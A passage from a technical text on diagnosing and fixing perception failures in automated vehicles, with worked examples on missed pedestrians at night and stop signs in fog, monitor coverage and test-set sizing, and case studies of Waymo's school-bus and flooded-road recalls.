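| Experiment | If the errors differ or decrease | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
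| Compare slices of the data with many and few training examples | Missing data is possible, as is anything else that differs between the slices | Missing data is probably not the main cause |
| Correct the training labels and retrain on the same images | Wrong labels contributed | These label errors did little harm |
| Change one factor in the image | The factor helps to trigger the error | The factor is irrelevant, or another condition is enough without it |
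| Retrain with added images of the failing condition | The images help, though perhaps no more than any others would | The camera or network may be unable to capture the condition, or the images were unsuitable |
| Change the sensor | The old sensor contributed | The sensor is not the limit, or the model cannot yet use the new images |
| Change the model but keep the data | The network's design or training contributed | The data or the sensor is the more likely cause |

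A slice is a group of test examples with something in common, such as all pedestrians at night. Comparing a model's performance across slices takes little effort but rarely establishes the cause of an error. The detector that Herd and colleagues tested did worse on rainy nights than in clear daylight, but these slices differ in light, weather and probably the number of training images, any of which could explain the gap.

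In a label audit, a second team labels a sample without seeing the original labels. Hawkins warns that errors become more likely as the labelling team grows and its members' practices diverge. The sample should come from the failing slice, because a random sample of a thousand pedestrians may include only ten in the dark. Auditors have to check correct detections as well as errors. If they removed bad labels only from the detector's misses, the detector would look better than it is.

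Labels can also differ between data sets without being wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues compared detectors trained on Cityscapes and BDD100K by testing both on BDD100K. Matching object names more leniently closed only about 5 per cent of the performance gap, so most of it must have come from other differences between the training sets.

The cleanest published examples of changing one factor come from simulation. Embacher and colleagues, for example, compared two sets of camera positions in identical scenes. Engineers can also change one factor in recorded data, as Yang and Bos did when they filtered snowflakes out of lidar scans.

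Editing an image can leave artifacts that change the detector's output. If an engineer brightens a pedestrian's coat and the detector then finds the pedestrian, the detector may be responding to a sharp edge left by the editing software rather than to the brightness. A control edit, such as replacing the coat with another of the same brightness, shows whether editing alone changes the result.

A retraining test also needs a control. In Qian and colleagues' test, the control was the generated Singapore images, which produced more than a third of the gain that the Boston-style images did. Without it, the whole gain from the Boston-style images would have looked like evidence that the data had lacked Boston scenes.

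Developers can also remove data and see whether the error appears, as Poh and colleagues did with data from Pittsburgh. The two planners' scores then fell almost only in Pittsburgh, which is good evidence that they depended on data from that city, because a general decline would have lowered their scores everywhere.

Comparing models helps show whether an error is specific to one design. In Bader and colleagues' simulations, four detectors were trained on the same images, but one performed better than the others with a new field of view, which suggests that the network's design also matters. An error is harder to interpret when every model makes it. When all five of Vassilev and colleagues' detectors missed the partly hidden stop sign, the sign may have been unrecognisable in the images, or gaps in the detectors' shared training data may have caused them all to miss it.

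### A worked diagnosis: pedestrians missed at night

In this invented example, a test car driving at night brakes late for a pedestrian in a dark coat. One engineer blames the low light, another the coat, and a third the small number of such pedestrians in the training data. The detector's requirements cover pedestrians in any clothing, by day and night, up to 40 metres away.

When the engineers replay the recording, the detector misses the pedestrian in 36 of 40 images. The car's own log shows the same 36 misses, so a difference between the workstation and the car's computer is unlikely to be the cause. When the engineers put the pedestrian's correct position in the object list, the planner brakes in time, so the fault lies in perception.

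The engineers then turn to the test data, which contain 400 labelled pedestrians in dark clothing at night, all 20 to 40 metres away. The detector misses 132 of them. A second team checks all 400 labels and finds that 17 belong to bins, posters and shop dummies, none of which the detector had reported as pedestrians. This leaves 115 misses among 383 people, or 30 per cent. After the same check, the other slices look much better:

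| Slice | Miss rate | Pedestrians in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Day, light clothing | 4% | 20,000 |
| Day, dark clothing | 5% | 18,000 |
| Night, light clothing | 8% | 3,000 |
| Night, dark clothing | 30% | 400 |

Dark clothing raises the miss rate by one percentage point by day, and night raises it by four for people in light clothing. If the two effects were additive, the detector would miss 9 per cent of people in dark clothing at night. The actual rate is clearly higher, but this combination is also the rarest in the training data, so the table is consistent with all three explanations.

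On a test track, the engineers change one factor at a time. A colleague crosses the car's path at the same spot 200 times in each of three conditions. The detector misses the colleague in 31 per cent of crossings with a dark coat, 9 per cent with a light coat, and 8 per cent with a dark coat under an extra lamp. The combination of low light and dark clothing triggers the error, and removing either prevents most of the misses. But the light coat and the lamp also make the images more like those common in the network's training data, so the test identifies the trigger but does not rule out a lack of training examples as the underlying cause.

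To find out whether the camera captured the 115 missed people at all, the engineers show volunteers the images of them, mixed with images of empty streets. The volunteers find 88 people and overlook 27, which is 7 per cent of the 383. Better training may not help much with those 27, though it could help a little because a network can sometimes use differences in brightness that people cannot see.

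Next, the engineers retrain the detector on different data. They train each version five times from different random starting points and average the results for people in dark clothing at night:

| Training data | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Original data | 30% |
| Original data with corrected labels | 29% |
| 4,000 more pedestrians by day | 28% |
| 4,000 more pedestrians at night in light clothing | 22% |
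| 4,000 more pedestrians at night in dark clothing | 14% |

The corrected labels mark 20 people in dark clothing whom the original team had overlooked, which had taught the network to treat them as background. One percentage point is about four people in this test, so the engineers could not distinguish the effect of either the corrected labels or the extra daytime pedestrians from chance. A different network trained on the original data missed 29 per cent, which gives no reason to blame the design. Adding the relevant night images cut the miss rate by more than half.

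Extra examples might also help a network detect people in poor images, so this improvement does not prove that missing data caused the misses. The engineers therefore remove data from a slice on which the detector performs well. When they reduce the number of people in light clothing at night from 3,000 to 400, the miss rate for this group rises from 8 to 17 per cent, so scarcity alone causes some misses. But with 400 examples of each group, the detector misses 30 per cent of people in dark clothing and only 17 per cent of those in light clothing, so people in dark clothing are also harder to detect for some other reason.

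The camera is a plausible cause. Connecting a more sensitive camera to the old network could worsen its performance, because the network was not trained on such images. In the most expensive experiment of the series, the engineers therefore mount both cameras side by side, record matching versions of the training and test data, and train a separate network for each camera.

| | Original amount of data | With 4,000 more people in dark clothing at night |
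|---|---|---|
| Original camera | 30% | 14% |
| More sensitive camera | 24% | 9% |

The added data reduce the miss rate by 15 or 16 percentage points, and the change of camera reduces it by 5 or 6. Of the causes the engineers can correct, the shortage of training examples is therefore larger than the camera's limited sensitivity. Low light and dark clothing are the triggering condition. The engineers still have to find out why the data were unbalanced. If nobody required images of people in dark clothing at night, the data requirements have a gap, although the detector's own requirements were adequate.

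### Several causes at once

The two remedies in this example help almost independently. Suppose instead that the added data alone had reduced the miss rate from 30 to 14 per cent, the better camera alone from 30 to 15, and both together from 30 to 12. Tested separately, the data would appear to remove 16 points and the camera 15, for a total of 31, but together they remove only 18. Either remedy can fix most of the same misses, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame between the original data and camera.

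The size of an effect also depends on how large the change is. Adding 400 pedestrian examples instead of 4,000 might have made the data look less important than the camera. A diagnosis can therefore support the claim that "4,000 more examples removed about half of the misses", but not that "half of the misses were due to missing data". The first claim is usually enough to choose a remedy.

Retraining can also change errors that nobody meant to change. If a new version finds more pedestrians because all its confidence scores have risen, it will probably also report more false pedestrians. The engineer should compare both versions at the same rate of false detections, because the old version might have matched the improvement with a lower confidence threshold.

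### What explanation maps can and cannot show

An explanation map, or heatmap, colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Sämann and colleagues hoped that experts could use such maps to find errors. For example, a map might show that a network recognises pedestrians by only part of the body, and so would miss someone whose legs are hidden behind a parked car. Burton is more reserved, and groups heatmaps with methods that may not directly measure the properties that cause errors but can complement other analyses.

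A missed pedestrian is hard to analyse with a saliency map because there is no detection to explain. The engineer has to choose another value, such as the highest pedestrian score near the person, and a different choice may produce a different map. If the map highlights the person's coat, the coat may have either raised or lowered the score. Some mapping methods mainly trace outlines already in the image. The engineer can check for this by replacing the network's learned parameters with random numbers and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it contains little information about what the network has learned.

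Even a reliable map only suggests what to test next. Suppose the map for a pedestrian detected at night highlights a street lamp above the person's head. The network may have learned a spurious correlation between pedestrians and lamps. Engineers can test this by hiding the lamp from the camera while it continues to light the person, since switching it off would also leave the pedestrian in the dark. If the detector then misses the pedestrian, it was relying on the lamp.

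## Revising the safety properties and checking the revision

In the night-time example, the engineers found that the detector missed pedestrians in dark coats mainly because the training data contained too few of them. If the engineers only add images and retrain the network, a later update could undo the improvement without failing any test. They therefore also have to revise the safety properties to specify how well the detector must find people in dark clothing at night, and then check that the revised system meets them.

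### Matching the revision to the cause

| What the engineers found | Revision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement covers the situation | A new guarantee | The car keeps following a police officer's instruction while a lorry hides the officer |
| An average hides failures in one condition | A separate target for that condition | The detector finds a stated share of stop signs in fog |
| The training data lack examples or contain wrong labels | A data requirement | The training data include at least 4,000 people in dark clothing at night |
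| Errors remain after retraining, but other information can reveal them | A runtime monitor with a required diagnostic coverage | A map check catches at least half of the stop signs that the detector misses in fog |
| Neither the model nor a monitor can cope | A narrower ODD | The car does not drive in dense fog |

The example of the police officer resembles a case behind a recall that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo car had a collision after following directions from an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. A requirement to recognise hand signals in each image does not specify what the car should do once it can no longer see the officer. Developers could add a guarantee that an instruction remains valid until an officer changes it or the car has cleared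 the junction.

A data requirement should not replace a performance requirement. In the night-time example, the added images cut the miss rate only to 14 per cent. If the performance requirement is a miss rate of at most 10 per cent, the detector is still inadequate even though the developers have met the data requirement.

The right monitor depends on the error and its cause. Burton suggests comparing the detector's output with data from another sensor to catch pedestrians missed through lack of generalisation, and using a plausibility check to catch false detections that result from spurious correlations. Such a check might reject a pedestrian who appears to move at 100 km/h. The only remedy in Burton's table for false detections caused by distribution shift is a monitor that recognises inputs unlike the training data. The table lists no monitor for objects assigned the wrong class, so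 developers would have to prevent those errors through training.

In the safety contract, a new guarantee adds a condition that the output must meet. A narrower ODD adds an assumption about the input, so the contract no longer covers dense fog. A separate target splits one contract into two, each with its own minimum probability. Data requirements and monitors help the system fulfil the contract without changing it.

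### Refining requirements and reporting limits

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to refine the AI safety requirements using what they learn from development, verification and validation. As Hawkins summarises the specification, they must justify each refined requirement as a reasonable way to achieve the safety requirements set at vehicle level, or to prevent or mitigate a functional insufficiency. A team whose detector misses too many signs could therefore raise the permitted number of misses only if a new vehicle-level analysis showed that the car would still be safe.

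Developers must tell the team responsible for the encompassing system about limits such as the one in the fog test, and also whenever the AI system does not fully conform to its requirements. They must list the known insufficiencies and the part of the input space to which each belongs. A useful entry would be "misses 5 per cent of stop signs when visibility is below 150 metres". The vehicle team could not tell from an entry such as "reduced performance in fog" how much compensation is needed or where.

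Developers' duties continue after release. They must plan the life cycle of their data sets to account for changed safety requirements and for insufficiencies that appear in operation. They must also provide for architectural measures, such as monitors, against insufficiencies that become known only after deployment. If they leave no spare computing capacity for another monitor, restricting the car's operation may be their only quick remedy.

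### A worked revision: stop signs in fog

Suppose a detector misses 0.1 per cent of stop signs in clear air and 5 per cent in fog, and that 1 per cent of the car's encounters with stop signs happen in fog. A miss here means that the car fails to detect the sign in time during the whole approach, not in a single frame. The overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.099% + 0.05% = 0.149%

The target is 0.125 per cent, or one sign in 800, and the detector does not meet it. Only 1 per cent of the encounters are in fog, but they account for a third of the misses.

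If the developers improve the detector only in fog, misses in clear air still use up 0.099 of the permitted 0.125 percentage points. This leaves 0.026 points for fog, and the highest tolerable miss rate in fog is

0.026% / 0.01 = 2.6%

If they leave the detector as it is and add a monitor, up to 2.6 of every 5 fog misses may remain, which is 52 per cent. The monitor must catch the rest:

1 − 2.6/5 = 48%

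If they exclude fog from the ODD and the car recognises fog reliably, only the clear-air rate of 0.1 per cent remains, which meets the target.

An overall target also permits a fourth solution, which is to improve detection only in clear air. Lowering the clear-air miss rate from 0.1 to 0.075 per cent would bring the total down to about 0.124 per cent, but the car would still miss one stop sign in 20 in fog. Clear-air images are easier to collect, so a team that has to meet only the overall figure might well choose this solution.

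The overall figure also depends on how often the car meets fog. If the operator extends its service to a foggy coast and the share of fog rises to 5 per cent, the same detector misses 0.345 per cent of stop signs:

| Share of encounters in fog | Overall miss rate before revision | Highest tolerable miss rate in fog | Required coverage of fog misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.149% | 2.6% | 48% |
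| 2% | 0.198% | 1.35% | 73% |
| 5% | 0.345% | 0.6% | 88% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 0.35% | 93% |

A detector that the developers had improved until it missed 2.6 per cent of signs in fog would miss 0.225 per cent of all signs on the coast, almost twice the limit, with no change to its software. Fog therefore needs its own target. If the target is 0.6 per cent, the overall limit holds as long as fog makes up no more than 5 per cent of encounters. The developers can list that share among the assumptions and monitor it in operation. If the target is 0.125 per cent, the limit holds for any share of fog.

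The right target depends on how the acceptance criterion treats individual journeys. A passenger travelling in fog faces the fog rate, even if the fleet drives mostly in sunshine. If the criterion is meant to protect people on each journey, 0.125 per cent is the more defensible target, though it would require a monitor with 97.5 per cent coverage or a far better detector.

### How much a monitor must catch

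Burton defines diagnostic coverage separately for each class of error k and requires

OT_k ≥ DC_k

where OT_k is the measured share of errors in the class that the monitor catches, and DC_k is the share it must catch for the system to meet its acceptance criterion. In the fog example, the class consists of the stop signs missed in fog, and DC_k is 48 per cent. A monitor that caught 90 per cent of the misses in clear air and none in fog would have a high average coverage and fail this requirement.

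In the formula, Burton counts the errors that the monitor detects, but elsewhere in the paper counts those whose danger the monitor averts. For example, a monitor that notices a missed stop sign 10 metres before the stop line has detected the error, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second can no longer stop before the line. Developers should therefore count only the errors that the monitor detects early enough to avert the danger.

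One candidate is a map of known stop signs. If the detector reports nothing where the map shows a sign, the car stops anyway. Fog does not affect the map, so the map's errors are unlikely to coincide with the detector's. However, the map can miss signs put up since its last update and temporary signs at roadworks.

Burton expects developers to combine several monitors. If two monitors each catch 30 per cent of fog misses independently, together they catch 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent, which is just enough. If both catch the same missed signs, such as large, close ones, together they still catch only 30 per cent. Burton also warns that some classes of error, such as false negatives, may have no effective monitor, in which case developers have to improve the model itself.

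Measuring the coverage takes many misses. If a monitor catches 12 of 20 fog misses, the measured coverage is 60 per cent, but the lower 95 per cent confidence limit is only about 39 per cent. If it catches 60 of 100, the limit rises to about 51 per cent, which is high enough for the monitor to pass. At a miss rate of 5 per cent, collecting 100 misses requires about 2,000 encounters with stop signs in fog. If fog is present for 1 per cent of ordinary driving, that requires about 200,000 stop-sign encounters in total.

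Retraining the detector can lower the coverage of an unchanged monitor. Suppose the old version misses 500 of 10,000 signs in fog and the monitor catches 250 of them, so 250 signs, or 2.5 per cent, remain undetected. A retrained version misses only 300. If the developers assume that coverage is still 50 per cent, they expect 150 undetected signs. But retraining tends to remove the easy misses, which the monitor may also have caught. If the monitor caught 180 of the 200 misses that retraining removed, it catches only 70 of the remaining 300, and 230 signs stay undetected. Coverage has dropped to 23 per cent, so the developers have to measure it again with every new version.

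### Excluding fog

Suppose the car recognises the fog before only half of its foggy encounters with stop signs and avoids those, for example by ending the journey. It still meets the signs in the other half, and misses about 0.124 per cent of all the signs it meets, just within the target. In a region where 5 per cent of encounters are foggy, it would have to recognise the fog before about 90 per cent of them to meet the target. Like the overall target, an exclusion with unreliable recognition can therefore be adequate in one region and inadequate in another.

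Falsely recognising fog also reduces availability. If the car mistakes clear air for fog in 2 per cent of clear encounters, it interrupts about twice as many journeys in clear air as it would in fog even if it recognised fog every time. Burton accepts that a convincing safety argument for many applications may require such limits on scenarios and availability.

Developers may not have to exclude all fog. Perhaps only a fifth of the foggy encounters are in dense fog, where the detector misses 21 per cent of signs, and the rest are in light fog, where it misses 1 per cent. The average across all fog is still 5 per cent. Excluding only dense fog would then lower the overall miss rate to about 0.107 per cent, and a car can probably recognise dense fog more easily than light fog. The image pre-processing in Hawkins's example could detect dense fog, because it can reject images that are too dark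 or too noisy, and a rejection can trigger a safe state of the whole vehicle. Light fog may not degrade an image enough for it to be rejected.

A lower speed is a milder restriction. A car braking gently from 20 metres per second needs 80 metres to stop, but from 10 metres per second it needs only 20 at the same deceleration. If the car slows down in fog, the developers can therefore reduce the distance within which the detector must find a sign. Burton classifies such speed limits as measures outside the machine-learning system that allow a less strict requirement on the model.

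### Fresh test data

Developers who have found failures in their test data cannot use the same data to show that they have fixed them. They chose the new training images because of those failures, and they may have trained several versions and kept the best. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 4 per cent in fog, and test all of them on the same 200 foggy encounters. Each version has a 19 per cent chance of missing no more than five signs, which would put it below the limit of 2.6 per cent. If the results are independent, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one version does so. The developers would probably pick a version that appears to pass, although none of them meets the target.

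Developers can use the old test data to choose a version and then test that version once on new recordings from other mornings and other roads. If it fails and they retrain it, those recordings become development data, and the next version must be tested on new ones. Each attempt uses up foggy recordings, so finishing the diagnosis before retraining helps save them.

New recordings should also resemble the car's actual surroundings more closely than the training data do. Hawkins asks for equal numbers of each kind of sign in the development data but considers this balance undesirable for verification. A test set with as many rare wildlife warnings as stop signs would misrepresent how often the car fails on an ordinary road.

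### Cases that used to pass

Retraining changes all of a network's parameters, so a version that does better in fog may miss signs that the old one found, even if the total number of misses falls. In 100,000 recorded encounters, the old version misses 149 signs, 99 in clear air and 50 in fog. The new version misses 20 in fog and still misses 99 in clear air, so its overall rate of 0.119 per cent meets the target. But it may have found 35 of the clear-air signs that the old version missed while missing 35 others that the old version found.

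Developers find these regressions by replaying every encounter that the old version handled correctly and listing those that now fail. A few scattered failures may be due to chance, because two networks trained on the same data from different starting points also disagree about some signs. Developers can estimate this effect by retraining on the old data and counting the signs for which the result changes. But if 30 of the 35 new misses are signs behind branches, the revision has probably created a new insufficiency, which developers need to treat like any other.

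The replay has to include the rest of the vehicle's software. A better detector may report fog-blurred signs with lower confidence than the old one ever did, and a planner tuned to the old scores may discard those detections. According to Hawkins's summary, ISO/PAS 8800 requires tests of the individual AI components, then the integrated AI system, and finally the AI system within the vehicle.

### Enough encounters

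The stricter the target, the more evidence the developers need. Suppose a team has corrected a fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses, and requires a failure rate below one in 2,000 encounters. By the zero-failure bound, showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/2,000) ≈ 5,990

independent encounters without a single failure. The test is also hard on good systems. A car that fails only once in 4,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of completing the 5,990 without a failure. If the team decides beforehand to allow one failure, it needs about 9,490 encounters, and the same car's chance of passing rises to 31 per cent. Developers who want to pass reliably have to aim for a failure rate far below the limit.

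The fog targets require less data. Developers need 114 foggy encounters without a miss to support a miss rate below 2.6 per cent, and 498 to support one below 0.6 per cent. If they relied on ordinary driving, with fog in 1 per cent of encounters, they would have to pass 11,400 stop signs for the first target and 49,800 for the second. They would do better to send test cars out on foggy mornings, to different signs on different days so that the encounters are closer to independent.

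Fleet operators often cannot wait for this evidence, because the faulty version is already on the road. Releasing a probable improvement quickly is reasonable if the old version is worse. But the operator should then start checking the remedy when it is released, and decide beforehand how many further failures would show that it had not worked.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses because of a change to how their software predicted what other road users intended to do, according to the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the change, which came in a release dated 20 August 2025, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its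 stop arm was still out.

This fault arose in prediction and in the priorities that the planner applied. The cars had first stopped or slowed for the buses, so a failure to detect them does not explain it. Replaying complete school-bus encounters after the August release might have exposed the fault, but testing only the object detector would not have.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events. The company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and of no collisions.

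Local authorities had also asked for a narrower ODD. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA cited 19 documented incidents in Austin, Texas, and asked whether the company had stopped operating during the times concerned, as requested, or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service in the school districts because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Such a restriction would have been easier to enforce than an exclusion of fog, since schools publish their hours and a car can follow them with only a clock and a map.

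On 12 January 2026, after the correction, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote-assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, with human drivers as far as the account indicates, also passed the bus.

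This incident had a different cause from the recalled fault. The recall corrected the car's priorities, and even a perfect correction could not prevent a wrong answer from a remote agent. Perception may have contributed, because the car's question to the agent suggests that the software was unsure about the bus or its signals, but NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Remote assistance was meant to compensate for such uncertainty, but here the agent's answer led a safely stopped car to commit a violation. The developers could add a guarantee, for example that a car already waiting for a possible school bus needs answers from more than one person before it moves.

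In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) gives the remedy date as 17 November 2025. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents.

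A majority of incidents after the remedy date does not prove that the remedy failed, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If 12 incidents happened in the nine weeks before the remedy, and the remedy cut the rate by two thirds, the fleet would then have four incidents in every nine weeks, or 16 in the following 36 weeks of school. So 16 of the 28 incidents would have happened after the remedy, and a growing fleet would make that share larger. But such a remedy would still be inadequate if the requirement was that the cars must hardly ever pass a stopped school bus.

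The published counts are too uncertain to show whether the update worked. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, places 19 Austin violations after the update, but NHTSA's letter had already cited 19 incidents when it asked whether Waymo planned to file a recall. Some of the 19 may therefore have happened before the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an incomplete measure, since the first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to one. Waymo's reply also omitted how many stopped school buses its cars had encountered since March, so the failure rate remains unknown.

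According to Wilson, Waymo has argued that recall procedures do not fit software that a company improves continuously. Fast updates let Waymo correct a whole fleet in under two weeks. But an earlier update had introduced the fault, so an operator that releases software often also has to repeat its regression tests often.

### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into floodwater, which swept it into a creek. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, which covers 3,791 vehicles, a car on a road with a higher speed limit "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The San Antonio car had detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed.

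Perception may not have been the cause. The car detected the water, so training the detector to find more floods would not obviously have helped. Perhaps the planner's rules permitted driving slowly through water of unknown depth. That would be a gap in the specification if nobody had decided what the car should do in this case, or a planning error if the car was supposed to stop.

Perception could still have contributed if the car misjudged the depth. In WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), Glen Chou of Georgia Tech said that such cars typically struggle to estimate precisely how deep a puddle is. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. Its engineers could test whether depth mattered by replaying the recording with the true depth added. If the planner then stops the car, the lack of an accurate depth estimate contributed, and if the car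 drives on, the planner's rules are at fault.

The revision would depend on the cause. Estimating water depth might require a new sensor and an accuracy target. If depth remains hard to measure, the developers could add a guarantee that the car stops before any water it cannot show to be shallow. The car would then stop for some harmless puddles, so they would also need to set a limit on unnecessary stops.

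On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the ODD as an interim remedy. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

A month after the San Antonio incident, a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta and stranded an empty Waymo car. The water rose before the National Weather Service issued any flood warning, watch or advisory and before Waymo's other internal triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo paused service in Atlanta and five other cities that month after flood incidents and forecasts of more rain.

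The exclusion thus had the same weak point as the exclusion of fog. It depended on signals arriving before the water, and in a flash flood they may not. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring, but it did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). No weather service can warn of such a flood, so the last protection is the car's own detection of the water and its decision to stop.

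The reports from Atlanta do not establish why the cars entered the water. A passenger told WSB-TV that her car slowed less than she expected before it hit a pool of water. The car may have detected the water late, misjudged its depth, or followed the same rule as in San Antonio. Engineers could use the car's recording to distinguish between these explanations, which they cannot do from one passenger's impression.

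Flooding also stopped Waymo's service in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not navigate flooded streets. The cars may have blocked the road by stopping before the water, which the April car failed to do, or they may have driven in and become stuck, in which case the earlier problem persisted. Waymo's construction-zone recall was also followed by another that month, and the company was still working on the remedy.
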